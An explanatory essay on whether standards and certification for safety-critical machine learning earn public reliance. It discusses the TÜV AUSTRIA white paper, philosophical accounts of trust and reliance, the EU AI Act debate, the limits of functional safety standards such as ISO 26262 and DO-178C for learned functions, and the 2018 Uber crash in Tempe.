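# Standards and certification for safety-critical machine learning, and whether they earn public reliance

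## Safety-critical machine learning and the argument for certifying it

Safety-critical machine learning is the use of machine learning for functions whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage, such as flight control, train braking and mechanical ventilation. For decades engineers built such functions from circuits and hand-written programs. In machine learning, a computer fits the function to example data, and developers now use this method in medical imaging, self-driving cars, avionics and mobile robots. Certification bodies and some machine-learning researchers argue that people will rely on such systems only if law, technical standards and independent certificates support them. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), an Austrian white paper, states the argument compactly.

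No engineer can promise perfect safety. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe if its risk is below the level society tolerates for that use. That level varies by setting, and in some settings it is extremely low. A military aircraft, for example, may carry more risk than the same aircraft in commercial service. In 2022, the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight every day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

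### How a learned function differs from a programmed one

An industrial robot arm might have a camera mounted above its work area that takes many images a second. Software classifies each image as "person" or "clear", and the controller stops the arm when the result is "person". If the software misses someone, the arm keeps moving with that person within reach. If it reports a person who isn't there, production stops unnecessarily, and a crew that deals with this every hour will look for a way to turn the software off.

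An older way to guard the same robot is a light curtain, a row of infrared beams across the entrance to the work area. A single rule stops the arm if anything breaks a beam, and an inspector can read that rule and compare it with the requirement. Nobody can write a comparable rule for detecting a person, in any posture and any clothing, from a few million pixel values, so the developer of the camera system collects examples and has an algorithm find the rule. The result is a learned function, a mapping from inputs to outputs that is derived from data rather than written by a programmer.

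The usual procedure is supervised learning. People gather images and attach the right answer, or label, to each. The developer chooses a type of model, typically a neural network, whose output depends on the image and on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Write *x*ᵢ for the *i*-th image, *z*ᵢ for its label, Φ for the weights and *f*(*x*ᵢ, Φ) for the network's output. Training is a search for the Φ that makes the total error over all the training images as small as possible:

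minimise over Φ: Σᵢ loss( *f*(*x*ᵢ, Φ), *z*ᵢ )

Here the loss is a number that grows as the output gets further from the label. The algorithm processes the images in small batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to lower the loss. When training ends, the developer freezes the weights, and the same image then always produces the same output.

The factory needs the network to perform well on new images, an ability specialists call generalisation, because the camera will never see the training images again. A network with enough weights can achieve a small error on its training images by memorising their peculiarities, yet do badly on everything else. Developers therefore hold back part of the labelled data as test data and measure the finished model on that. It is easy to get this separation wrong. Winter and colleagues describe several research groups that reported near-perfect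 prediction of premature birth from a public dataset of recordings from pregnant women. The groups had duplicated the rare premature cases before dividing the data, so copies of the same recordings were in both the training set and the test set.

Even a clean test relies on the assumption that the test images and the images the camera will capture in service are independent samples from the same unchanging process. That assumption may fail if someone moves the camera, adds a night shift or issues new overalls. Such a change is called distribution shift. The National Academies concede that theorems can bound the error on new data, but add that their conditions do not hold in practice.

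People often call learned functions black boxes. Winter and colleagues object to the term, rightly pointing out that anyone with access to the model can trace and repeat every arithmetic step from image to output. They also admit that no human can take in the whole computation. In ordinary software such as the light curtain's program, an inspector can find the line about the beam, but no line in the camera's software defines a person. The inspector can instead examine the data, the training method and the measured performance.

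### Legal norms, standards, certificates and accreditation

If the factory buys the camera system from a manufacturer, several kinds of document may come with it or support it, and the argument for certification depends on distinguishing between them.

A legal norm is a binding rule of law, such as a statute, a regulation or a rule for approving a type of vehicle. A standard is a document of technical requirements or guidance that a standards body has agreed on. The current text of the EU regulation on standardisation (European Union, 2024) defines a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". A standard can still become binding if a buyer writes it into a contract or a legislature prescribes it.

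Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international standard vocabulary, sorts these procedures by who carries them out. The manufacturer may assess its own camera system, the factory may assess it as the buyer, or an outside body that neither supplies nor uses it may do so. A certificate is the outside body's written statement that the system meets the requirements. The manufacturer's own statement is called a declaration.

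The CE mark alone does not show that a product has had an outside examination, though it is easy to misread that way. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), only the manufacturer or its authorised representative may affix the mark, and by affixing it the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's conformity with the applicable EU law. Some of those laws also require an outside examination.

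Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body or laboratory is competent and impartial in a particular kind of assessment. Each EU country appoints a single national body to grant it, which must operate without profit and may not sell the services it oversees. Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate that national body. The accreditation body vouches for the certifier and the certifier vouches for the product, so a worker beside the robot is several steps removed from anyone who has examined the camera. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, conveys assurance but does not by itself provide "contractual or other legal guarantees".

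The word "norm" can also mislead, because much of this literature comes from German-speaking countries, where *Norm* means a formal standard. The German version of the EU's standardisation regulation, *Verordnung (EU) Nr. 1025/2012* (2012), has *Norm* wherever the English has "standard". *1x1 der Normung*, a guide for small firms from DIN, Germany's national standards institute, defines a *Norm* as a document agreed by consensus and adopted by a recognised institution. It reserves *Standardisierung* for a quicker process that can proceed without full consensus. This is very probably why the Austrian white paper, written in English, lists "standards" and "norms" side by side. An English reader could wrongly take "norms" to mean laws or social customs.

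### The Austrian white paper

Winter and colleagues published their paper in Vienna in March 2021. Five of the eight authors worked for TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing, inspection and certification company with about 2,000 employees. The other three came from the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz. One of them was Sepp Hochreiter, who published the long short-term memory network, an influential design for learning from sequences, with Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997. The team had unusual expertise in both certification and machine learning. But a company that sells certification helped write the case for needing it, which is a reason to check each step of the argument.

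Their argument starts from reliance, which is roughly the willingness to act on the expectation that a system will do its job. They hold that a new technology succeeds only if the people it affects rely on its safety, and that society expresses that reliance through standards, norms, accreditations and certificates. They think some initial distrust of learned functions is reasonable, less because of the methods than because of the people using them. Drag-and-drop tools let almost anyone build a model, and a beginner may report training-set performance as if it were test-set performance. Independent experts, published criteria and the reputation of an accredited body are supposed to address that distrust. They conclude that as safety-critical applications emerge, standards and certification will build reliance and bring broad public acceptance.

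The paper describes the four tools as *expressing* reliance in its abstract but as *building* it in its conclusion. A certificate that expresses reliance records confidence that somebody already has, while one that builds reliance changes what other people are prepared to do. Only the second leads to acceptance, and the paper asserts that effect without measuring it. It also calls all four tools "lawful regulations", although most standards are voluntary and a certificate carries no legal guarantee of its own, so any compulsion in the scheme must come from actual law.

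The 2021 paper offered a much narrower certification than it argued for. Its audit catalogue, the list of requirements TÜV AUSTRIA uses to examine a system, covers only supervised learning in low-risk uses. Applications are graded on four levels by the worst consequence of a failure, and only the lowest two are accepted. The second level allows for limited, temporary injury, and the third begins where someone could die or suffer lifelong impairment. A robot arm can cause either, so the camera that guards it falls outside the catalogue. The paper describes fully autonomous robots in workspaces shared with people as still some time away from certification.

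The catalogue is limited to supervised learning because each labelled example has a known right answer against which an examiner can measure the system. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, has no such answers. Nobody can say whether a program that plays the board game Go has found the correct move, only whether it tends to win. The limit on risk exists partly because more experience is needed, and partly because every test relies on the statistical assumption that the data in service match the test data and will continue to do so. The paper acknowledges that this may not hold for high-risk uses such as automated driving, where a car trained on one region's roads may end up on another's.

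TÜV AUSTRIA then used the catalogue in several pilot projects, according to *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023). The paper describes the resulting certificate as the only one then on sale that covered the quality of the finished product as well as the development process. According to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), the full catalogue is still not public, so other auditors cannot apply it.

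### The argument in seven premises

Winter and colleagues never lay out their argument step by step. The reconstruction below is not in their own words, and it includes unstated claims that the conclusion needs.

1. Wide use of safety-critical machine learning depends on the reliance of people who cannot check the system themselves.
2. Existing safety rules do not suffice for learned functions.
3. Law and standards can state requirements that fit learned functions.
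4. It is possible to establish whether a given system meets those requirements.
5. An independent body can attest that it does, and can keep the attestation current.
6. The attestation makes people more willing to rely on the system.
7. The system deserves that reliance.

The claim that existing rules fall short has support from outside the certification business. The National Academies judge that present risk-management techniques may not be fully sufficient once machine learning becomes part of a safety system, and call for new standards, regulations and testing methods. That call supports the case for certification but also weakens it, because it implies that suitable requirements and tests were still partly missing in 2025. Writing a requirement also doesn't ensure that it can be checked. "The camera shall reliably detect persons" cannot be tested until someone specifies how reliably,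 and for which people in which lighting. A requirement that the developer keep records of the training data is easy to check, but a camera whose developer complies can still miss every worker who crouches.

The claim that wide use depends on reliance sounds like the safest of the seven, but it is weaker than the slogan that people will rely on such systems *only* if they are certified. The slogan is true only if nothing else could persuade people to rely on them, including a long record without accidents, a convincing demonstration or a manufacturer's good name. The National Academies observe that people in lower-risk sectors commonly accept demonstrations and testimonials, and that new products can reach users with trust presumed until something fails. The slogan therefore looks doubtful as a description of what people wait for, although the committee wants manufacturers to start showing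 that a system is sufficiently safe before it goes into broad use.

Another obstacle may remain even if the public is confident in machine learning. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, holds that the difficulty of integrating machine learning into safety-critical applications has sharply limited its productive impact. If developers cannot yet show that a learned function performs well enough, they need better systems and better tests before a certification body can certify it.

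The last two premises, that a certificate makes people more willing to rely on a system and that the system deserves this reliance, are the easiest to confuse. Whether the system deserves it depends on how the camera performs in that factory, on that shift. A certificate could persuade people to rely on a system that doesn't deserve it, and a worker who then stepped inside the robot's reach would be worse off than one who had never heard of the certificate and kept away. The National Academies seem aware of this. They expect standards and regulation to help build user confidence, but they decline to advocate broad public trust in safety-critical systems with learned components, and prefer to keep the public informed of the risks and benefits.

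## Reliance, trust and acceptance

Reliance, acceptance and trustworthiness are easier to define than trust. Reliance is acting on the expectation that a system will do what it is meant to do. A worker who walks up to the robot while the camera is running relies on the camera, even if he complains about it every day. Acceptance is willingness to use a system or to tolerate its use by others. A works council that agrees to the camera accepts it without ever going near the robot. Trustworthiness is a property of whatever people rely on. A trustworthy system is able to do what people rely on it to do, and a trustworthy person is also willing to do it.

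Winter and colleagues chose the word "reliance" over "trust" because people already speak of the "reliability" of technical products, which suits certification, and because "trust" has other meanings in fields such as cryptography. Both reasons concern vocabulary, and they don't keep to the choice. In the same introduction, they call certificates tools to express "this trust". They also write that most certification depends on trust in the auditors' competence and judgement, a use of the word that is easier to defend because auditors are people.

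### How trust differs from reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1986) defines trust as reliance on another person's good will. It means "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", and so it leaves room for betrayal. Her example of reliance without trust is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his habits, not his good will. Reliance can also outlast trust. After someone has poisoned food on a local shop's shelves, people may have no choice but to keep buying there, relying on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners or on the shopkeeper's concern for profit.

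Another philosopher, Katherine Hawley, distinguished trust from reliance differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she held that trust requires a commitment from the other party, whatever that party's motives. Colleagues can rely on someone who always brings too much lunch to work, but that person never promised to feed them, so they have no complaint on a day when nothing is left over.

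Hawley's account fits commerce better than Baier's. A manufacturer that signs a declaration of conformity has made a commitment, however its staff feel about the people who will work beside the machine. Yet Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, reports that Hawley doubted anyone can trust a group as opposed to relying on it. If she was right, nobody strictly trusts a manufacturer or a certification body. Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*, find it plausible that people can trust groups, and give the example of a hospital. A patient may judge the hospital reliable because its procedures are complete and up to date, but still not trust it because she doubts that the staff care or will follow the procedures.

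Machines are a clearer case than groups. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, lists five conditions for trusting another party with a task. The truster has confidence in the other party, believes it competent, is vulnerable to what it does, may feel betrayed if it fails, and expects it to act from good will or obligation. Ryan concludes that AI can meet the first three conditions, which amount to reliance, but not the last two, because it feels nothing towards anyone and cannot bear responsibility. He also worries that calling a system trustworthy directs attention away from the people who built and deployed it, who should answer for its failures.

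Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) object in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that "reliance" describes people's relationship with AI systems badly, because people attribute intentions to these systems and can feel betrayed by them. That account may describe people's feelings accurately, but feeling betrayed by a car does not show that the car has betrayed anyone. The account also fits a chatbot better than a train's brake controller, which few passengers think of as having intentions. "Reliance" therefore seems the better word for what people do with a safety-critical system, and "trust" for their attitude to the people behind it.

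There is a stronger argument for Winter and colleagues' choice than the two they gave. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom Ryan quotes, expects competent people with the same evidence to reach similar judgements of reliability, but does not expect them to agree on whom to trust. An examiner can gather evidence about a camera's reliability and publish a conclusion that other examiners could check, but cannot use a comparable procedure to determine whether a worker should trust the manufacturer.

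### When a system deserves reliance

In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill called the aim of having more trust "stupid". She wanted more trust in the trustworthy but none in the untrustworthy, such as the fraudster Bernard Madoff, to whom savers had handed their money. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have a similar idea. In a 2004 paper that Jacovi and colleagues draw on, John Lee and Katrina See described trust in automation as calibrated when it matches what the automation can do.

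Reliance can be poorly calibrated in two ways. Over-reliance, which researchers also call misuse, is relying on a system for a task, or in conditions, where its performance does not justify it. Under-reliance, or disuse, is declining to rely on a system where its performance does justify it. A worker who reaches past the robot arm at dusk, when the camera often misses people, over-relies on the camera. A crew that disables a good camera and goes back to watching the arm by eye under-relies on it, and may be in more danger.

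Neither error can be defined without a stated task, so Jacovi and colleagues define trust relative to a contract, meaning any explicit or implicit statement of what the system is supposed to do and in what setting. Their example is a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right only half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation shows that the model does well on one kind of case and badly on another, which an average score would hide, a user can still rely on it for the first kind and ignore it for the second. For the same reason, saying that a camera "is reliable" means little without saying for which people, in what light and at what distance.

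Calibration compares a level of trust with a level of performance, and the two can match by luck. Jacovi and colleagues ask for more. They call a person's trust *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a user trusts a system because its screens look polished. Well-funded developers tend to build both good screens and good models, so the user's trust may be correct, but it would stay the same if the model got worse. Jacovi and colleagues turn this into an experiment with three steps:

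1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how well it really performs, for instance by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. The polished screen shows that "warranted" and "calibrated" trust can differ, although Jacovi and colleagues treat them as nearly equivalent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) separates them because trust can be appropriate without being warranted. The difference matters most after distribution shift. If the factory's new overalls make the camera worse, workers whose confidence came from its performance have some chance of noticing, while workers whose confidence matched its performance only by luck have none.

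The same test applies to a certificate. Suppose the developer swaps the camera's network for a worse one before the examination. If the examiner would then refuse the certificate, people who cannot measure the camera's performance can learn about it from the certificate, and their reliance on the certificate is warranted. If the examiner reads only the development records, and the records look the same, the worse camera gets the same certificate. Reliance on the certificate would then be unwarranted, even in a factory where the camera happens to work well. In the strict version of this requirement given by Jacovi and colleagues, only a system that can keep the contract should be able to pass the evaluation, and the test cases must be distributed like those the system will meet in use.

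They also allow non-experts to use an expert's opinion in place of their own. The expert need not be exposed to the danger. An auditor, for example, can examine the camera and then leave. They note that whether the expert deserves to be believed is a matter of trust between people, which their definition of warranted trust does not cover.

### A passenger, a pedestrian and a radiologist

The first premise of the argument for certification is that wide use depends on reliance by people who cannot check the system themselves. This premise looks different depending on who those people are.

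A passenger accepts a driverless taxi by getting in, and she relies on it for her life. She cannot inspect the driving software, and she could have taken the bus. She may trust the operator, but she doesn't have to. Like Baier's shoppers, she may suppose that the operator cares nothing for her and still expect it to keep its cars safe for fear of lawsuits. Ryan gives a similar example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on his behaviour without trusting him. The premise is true of the passenger almost by definition, since riding in the taxi is a way of relying on it, and the taxis would run empty without passengers.

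A pedestrian who crosses in front of the same taxi relies on it to stop. He never chose to share the road with it and may have signed a petition to have it removed, so he can rely on the taxi without trusting its operator or accepting its presence. Ryan points out that people who delegate nothing to AI are still vulnerable to it. Wide use of the taxis forces the pedestrian to rely on them, which reverses the premise that wide use depends on public reliance. Wide use may still need his tolerance, since enough objectors can persuade a city to withdraw permission.

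A radiologist with a long list of scans to read before evening may follow a system's marks for suspected tumours because she has no time to check them. Ho and Caals call relying on something without looking into its capabilities "simple trust", and they list lack of time among its causes. By Baier's or Hawley's standard, her reliance is not trust. It is hardly acceptance either if she would switch the system off given another hour, although the hospital that bought the system has accepted it. The National Academies observe that machine learning is now common in medical imaging, where it advises a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient's safety. This arrangement protects the patient only if the practitioner has time to check its advice. The radiologist may already rely on the system too much, and a certificate that made her more confident in it could make the problem worse.

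Wide use, then, requires people who have a choice to rely on the technology, and those with the power to stop it, such as buyers, employers, licensing authorities and voters, to accept it. It does not strictly require trust. The European Commission took a different view in 2020, calling lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) quotes that claim and finds the underlying research less clear. People who trust the institutions that manage a risk tend to find the risk acceptable, but either attitude could cause the other, or both could reflect a general liking for the technology.

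The first premise therefore holds only in a narrower form, and it leaves out some of the people with most at stake. A certificate cannot help the pedestrian by persuading him, because he will probably never see it. It helps him only if the examination behind it kept a dangerous taxi off his street. The same goes for many users of public services, who often have no alternative to a service that uses AI, as Laux and colleagues note. All of these people depend on the last premise, that the system deserves the reliance placed on it.

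### Should public trust be the goal?

The National Academies' committee makes fairly concrete proposals for keeping people informed, rather than advocating broad public trust. An independent, publicly funded body would regularly publish safety analyses of deployed systems, much as crash-test results are published now. Operators would have to report crashes and near misses caused by perception errors. The committee also wants the public to be taught about the limits of machine learning, to prevent overconfidence. A good reason to prefer these measures to a campaign for trust is that such a campaign could increase reliance on good and bad systems alike.

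A defender of trust can answer that people still have to trust somebody even when they have information. Few pedestrians will read incident statistics, and those who do depend on whoever compiled them. Laux and colleagues, following O'Neill, similarly argue that lay citizens, who cannot assess all the evidence, must trust the mechanisms that hold developers to account. The committee partly concedes this when it calls learning from incidents essential for maintaining trust.

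The reply is sound, but it supports trust in a competent monitor, not in machine learning in general. The two aims also differ in what counts as success, and on this point the committee's is better. If the published figures showed that one company's taxis were unusually dangerous, and passengers stopped using them, the committee's plan would have worked, even though the result would be a setback for a campaign to build public trust.

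Laux and colleagues argue separately that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, conflates being trustworthy with posing an acceptable risk. The proposal called for high-risk systems to be assessed before they reached the market, to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness", and required any remaining risk to be acceptable. Their analysis is limited to AI in public institutions.

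They give several reasons for keeping the two apart. Under the proposal, technical experts, mostly the developers' own, would judge which risks were acceptable, although citizens may see the same risks very differently. The proposal defined roles for providers, users and distributors but none for the people a system makes decisions about. Trustworthiness also has to be maintained through continuing controls and accountability, so a single assessment before sale cannot settle it. Finally, the label could raise trust without improving the system. For example, a human overseer with no real influence on the outcome might still reassure the public. Solaiman (2025), in *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, reports related criticism from healthcare, where trust depends on relationships among patients, providers and regulators that a focus on risk can miss.

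Ho and Caals answer the charge. They read the Act as using acceptable risk to align AI systems with regulation, and its requirements as proxies for trustworthiness, just as a driving test is a proxy for careful driving rather than a definition of it. They also deny that the Act tries to engineer trust. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* gives them some support by observing that the Act promotes trustworthy AI but sets no explicit policy goal for human trust.

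No system is free of risk, so some threshold of acceptable risk is hard to avoid. While the Act was under negotiation, the options included reducing risks "as far as possible" and asking what is "reasonably" acceptable. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute found the second option more compatible with trustworthy AI and with a proportionate burden on developers.

Ho and Caals' reply addresses the charge of confused definitions, but not who sets the threshold. A driving test works as a proxy partly because public authorities decide what counts as a pass. If the developer of a self-driving taxi decides what risk to pedestrians is acceptable, pedestrians bear that risk without having a say in it or benefiting from the ride.

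## Why older safety standards do not cover learned functions

Functional safety is a method engineers use to turn a tolerable level of risk into technical requirements, and it long predates the use of neural networks in machines. It is named after the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control and protection functions working correctly. The second premise of the argument for certification is that existing functional safety rules are not enough for learned functions.

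The central standard is IEC 61508, which dates from about 1998 and applies to electrical and electronic safety functions in any industry. Committees have adapted it for particular industries, and ISO 26262 is the version for cars. Aircraft software has its own guidance, DO-178C, which follows much the same logic.

### From a hazard to a failure rate

In this method, analysts consider the harm before the equipment. At the factory, the main hazard is that the robot arm could strike a worker. Analysts estimate how often that would happen without protection and how bad the injuries would be, then compare the result with the risk they regard as tolerable. Together, the protective measures must reduce the risk to that level. A fence and some training may provide part of the reduction, and the analysts assign the rest to a safety function, such as stopping the arm when a person comes within reach.

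Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* explains that two kinds of requirement then apply. One specifies what the function must do, and the other specifies how likely it must be to do it. IEC 61508 grades the second kind on four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. For a function that has to act often, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure here is one that could leave the arm moving with a person beside it, while a needless stop counts as a safe failure.

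*IEC 62061*, a page from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the ranges for the first three levels in machinery. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, gives the range for the fourth.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures in continuous running |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 years |
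| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 110,000 years |

These figures suit parts that wear out. Engineers have records of how often relays stick, so they can add up the failure rates for the sensor, the computer and the brake and see which level the whole chain reaches. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming mistake causes what the standards call a systematic failure, which recurs under the same conditions and which only a design change can remove. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that developers therefore meet a SIL for software by applying more rigorous techniques as the level rises, to leave fewer mistakes in the program.

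### From a requirement to a line of code

ISO 26262, the car standard, uses levels from A to D, with D the most demanding. The level depends on how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control the car. DO-178C, the aircraft guidance, uses levels from E to A, with A the most demanding. Level A is for software whose failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing.

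Both then require developers to refine each safety requirement in stages until it becomes code, and to check every stage against the one before. For example, a light curtain, which is a row of infrared beams, can guard the robot in place of the camera. The hazard is that the arm strikes a worker, so the safety requirement is that the arm stops when anything enters its work area. The software requirement might be to cut the power if a beam is interrupted or the gate is open, and one line of the program does this. An inspector can follow the links in either direction and check which requirement any line serves.

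Testers also measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code their tests have exercised. They derive the tests from the requirements, so a line that no test reaches suggests a missing test, a missing requirement or code that nobody asked for. For level A, DO-178C demands a strict form called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, in which testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough for the light curtain's line:

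1. Beams clear, gate shut: the arm runs.
2. One beam interrupted, gate shut: the arm stops.
3. Beams clear, gate open: the arm stops.

If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the arm would keep running in the second test and expose the mistake. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but as few as eleven tests can achieve MC/DC. Hayhurst's NASA tutorial, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, gives a five-step procedure that an assessor can use to check a claim of MC/DC without special tools.

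### The same steps with a learned function

The first stage still works for the camera. "The arm shall stop whenever a person is within reach" is a clear requirement that addresses an obvious hazard. The next stage should define a person in terms the software can use, but the refinement fails here because no list of cases is complete. A person may be crouching, carrying a sheet of cardboard or visible only as one arm behind a pillar.

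Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, found that the 2011 edition of the car safety standard assumes a complete specification of what each component does. Developers of a learned function have a training set instead, which is necessarily incomplete. Drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, Salay and colleagues suggest that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable", because people grasp such categories partly through examples.

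They propose relaxing the demand for a complete specification where a function requires perception, rather than leaving the function out of cars. Developers could still specify what the training data must contain and add partial rules. For example, a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall would remove some false alarms. Such rules help, but the workers a camera misses are usually of ordinary height, so this rule would not prevent those misses.

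Tracing requirements to the code also fails. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce one total error, so no particular weight implements the requirement about crouching workers. Retraining can produce very different weights that perform about equally well, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. Khlaaf says that a model's design determines how it learns, but not what it will learn.

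Structural coverage is easy to achieve for the camera's software but gives little evidence that the camera works. The software multiplies numbers by weights, adds the results and repeats this for each layer. The same few loops run for every image, so a single photograph of an empty floor executes nearly every line. Many networks also contain a branch that replaces negative sums with zero, but a few ordinary images will usually exercise both outcomes. If someone replaced the trained weights with random numbers, coverage would be much the same, although the camera could no longer tell a worker from a pallet.

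Another problem is that developers deliver a learned function knowing that it will sometimes be wrong, whereas developers of ordinary software try to remove every mistake they find. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the SIL ranges with the typical accuracy target for AI models, 80–99%. The comparison is crude because accuracy is measured per decision and the SIL ranges are in failures per hour, but the gap remains large when both are expressed per hour. If a worker steps within reach of the arm ten times an hour and the camera misses one approach in a hundred, there is one dangerous failure every ten hours. SIL 2 allows fewer than one in a million hours, so the camera would have to miss fewer than one approach in ten million.

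Taking many images a second adds limited protection, because successive images of the same crouching worker are almost identical and the network is likely to get them all wrong. It is also unclear which of the older rules should apply to these misses. The same image always produces the same output, so a miss resembles a systematic failure. But the images the camera captures depend on chance, so misses occur at a rate, as relay failures do. Developers can estimate that rate by testing, but the established rules for software are based on the rigour of the techniques used, not on a measured failure rate.

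Finally, the camera can cause harm even when nothing has broken. At dusk, the lens, cable, computer and brake may all work while the network classifies a worker in grey overalls as "clear". ISO 26262 defines a hazard as harm from "malfunctioning behaviour", which Salay and colleagues consider too narrow. They give the example of a driver who overestimates an automated steering function and stops watching the road. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) notes that a later companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with functions that are inadequate but not faulty.

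Duplicating the equipment, a standard remedy for faults, does not help here either. Rausand describes a diagnostic check that compares the data in two units and reports any difference. Two copies of the same network would both miss the worker, so the check would find no difference to report. Salay and colleagues recommend using different models trained on different data, so that a difference between their outputs can reveal a miss, but this works only if the models don't both miss the same things.

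### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) states that the driving system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

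The automated driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, while the car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour. It classified her first as a vehicle, then kept switching between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, and never classified her as a pedestrian. Developers of automated cars use machine learning for tasks like recognising objects, so this part of the failure probably came from the learned function.

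The other failures were in the design. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. It also had no way to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres, and the system did not alert the operator when that second began. After the delay, if the maximum permitted braking could not prevent the crash, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

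Two other protections were missing. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below ten miles an hour in the other three. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and had spent about a third of her driving time looking down. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

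The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The Tempe crash, sometimes cited as evidence that new standards are needed, only partly supports that claim. It shows that a system can kill without a broken component, and no inspection of the code could be expected to reveal that the classifier would keep changing how it classified this particular woman. But an ordinary hazard analysis should have covered a pedestrian crossing mid-block, and Uber's own training course prepared operators for jaywalkers. The NTSB's remedy was also traditional. It held that Uber should have anticipated recognition errors and added further layers of protection. Much of what went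 wrong came from neglecting established safety practice, and identifying those failures would not have required new rules for neural networks.

### Assessments from 2017 to 2026

ISO 26262 lists 75 software techniques, 34 of which concern individual components. Salay and colleagues judged that about 40% of those 34 do not apply to a learned component. One, for example, forbids using a variable name for more than one purpose, a rule that has no counterpart in a set of weights. Others carry over directly, such as fault injection, which testers can do by breaking a network's connections or changing its weights at random. Among the techniques that the standard highly recommends, most of those that carry over belong to the lower safety levels, so the standard fits learned components least well at the levels meant for the most dangerous failures.

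They found no mismatch in the analysis of failures, because a learned component, like most other software, fails by giving a wrong output for some input. They proposed restating the required techniques by their purpose, for example by replacing a rule about variable names with a general requirement for clarity. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), went through the software part of the standard requirement by requirement, adapting it to supervised learning and adding requirements where it found gaps. Much of the old text could be kept, which suggests that the older standards are incomplete for learned functions but that functional safety need not be discarded.

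Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020, with an emphasis on transport. They traced the difficulty of certification to the fact that training infers rules from data instead of having programmers write them, so a specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. They concluded that no method then existed for certifying machine-learning software. They judged ISO 21448 a useful advance but found it lacked strict criteria for problems such as unfamiliar inputs.

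That was five years ago, and standards bodies have since published guidance for learned functions, but assessments of the older documents have barely changed. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) write that conventional functional safety standards have traditionally failed to address the characteristics of this software. They cite the 2017 analysis for this claim, so they add little independent evidence. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) reports that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. That omission alone proves little, since a general standard need not name every technology. More importantly, the paper finds that even the newer documents do not fully cover the networks' limitations.

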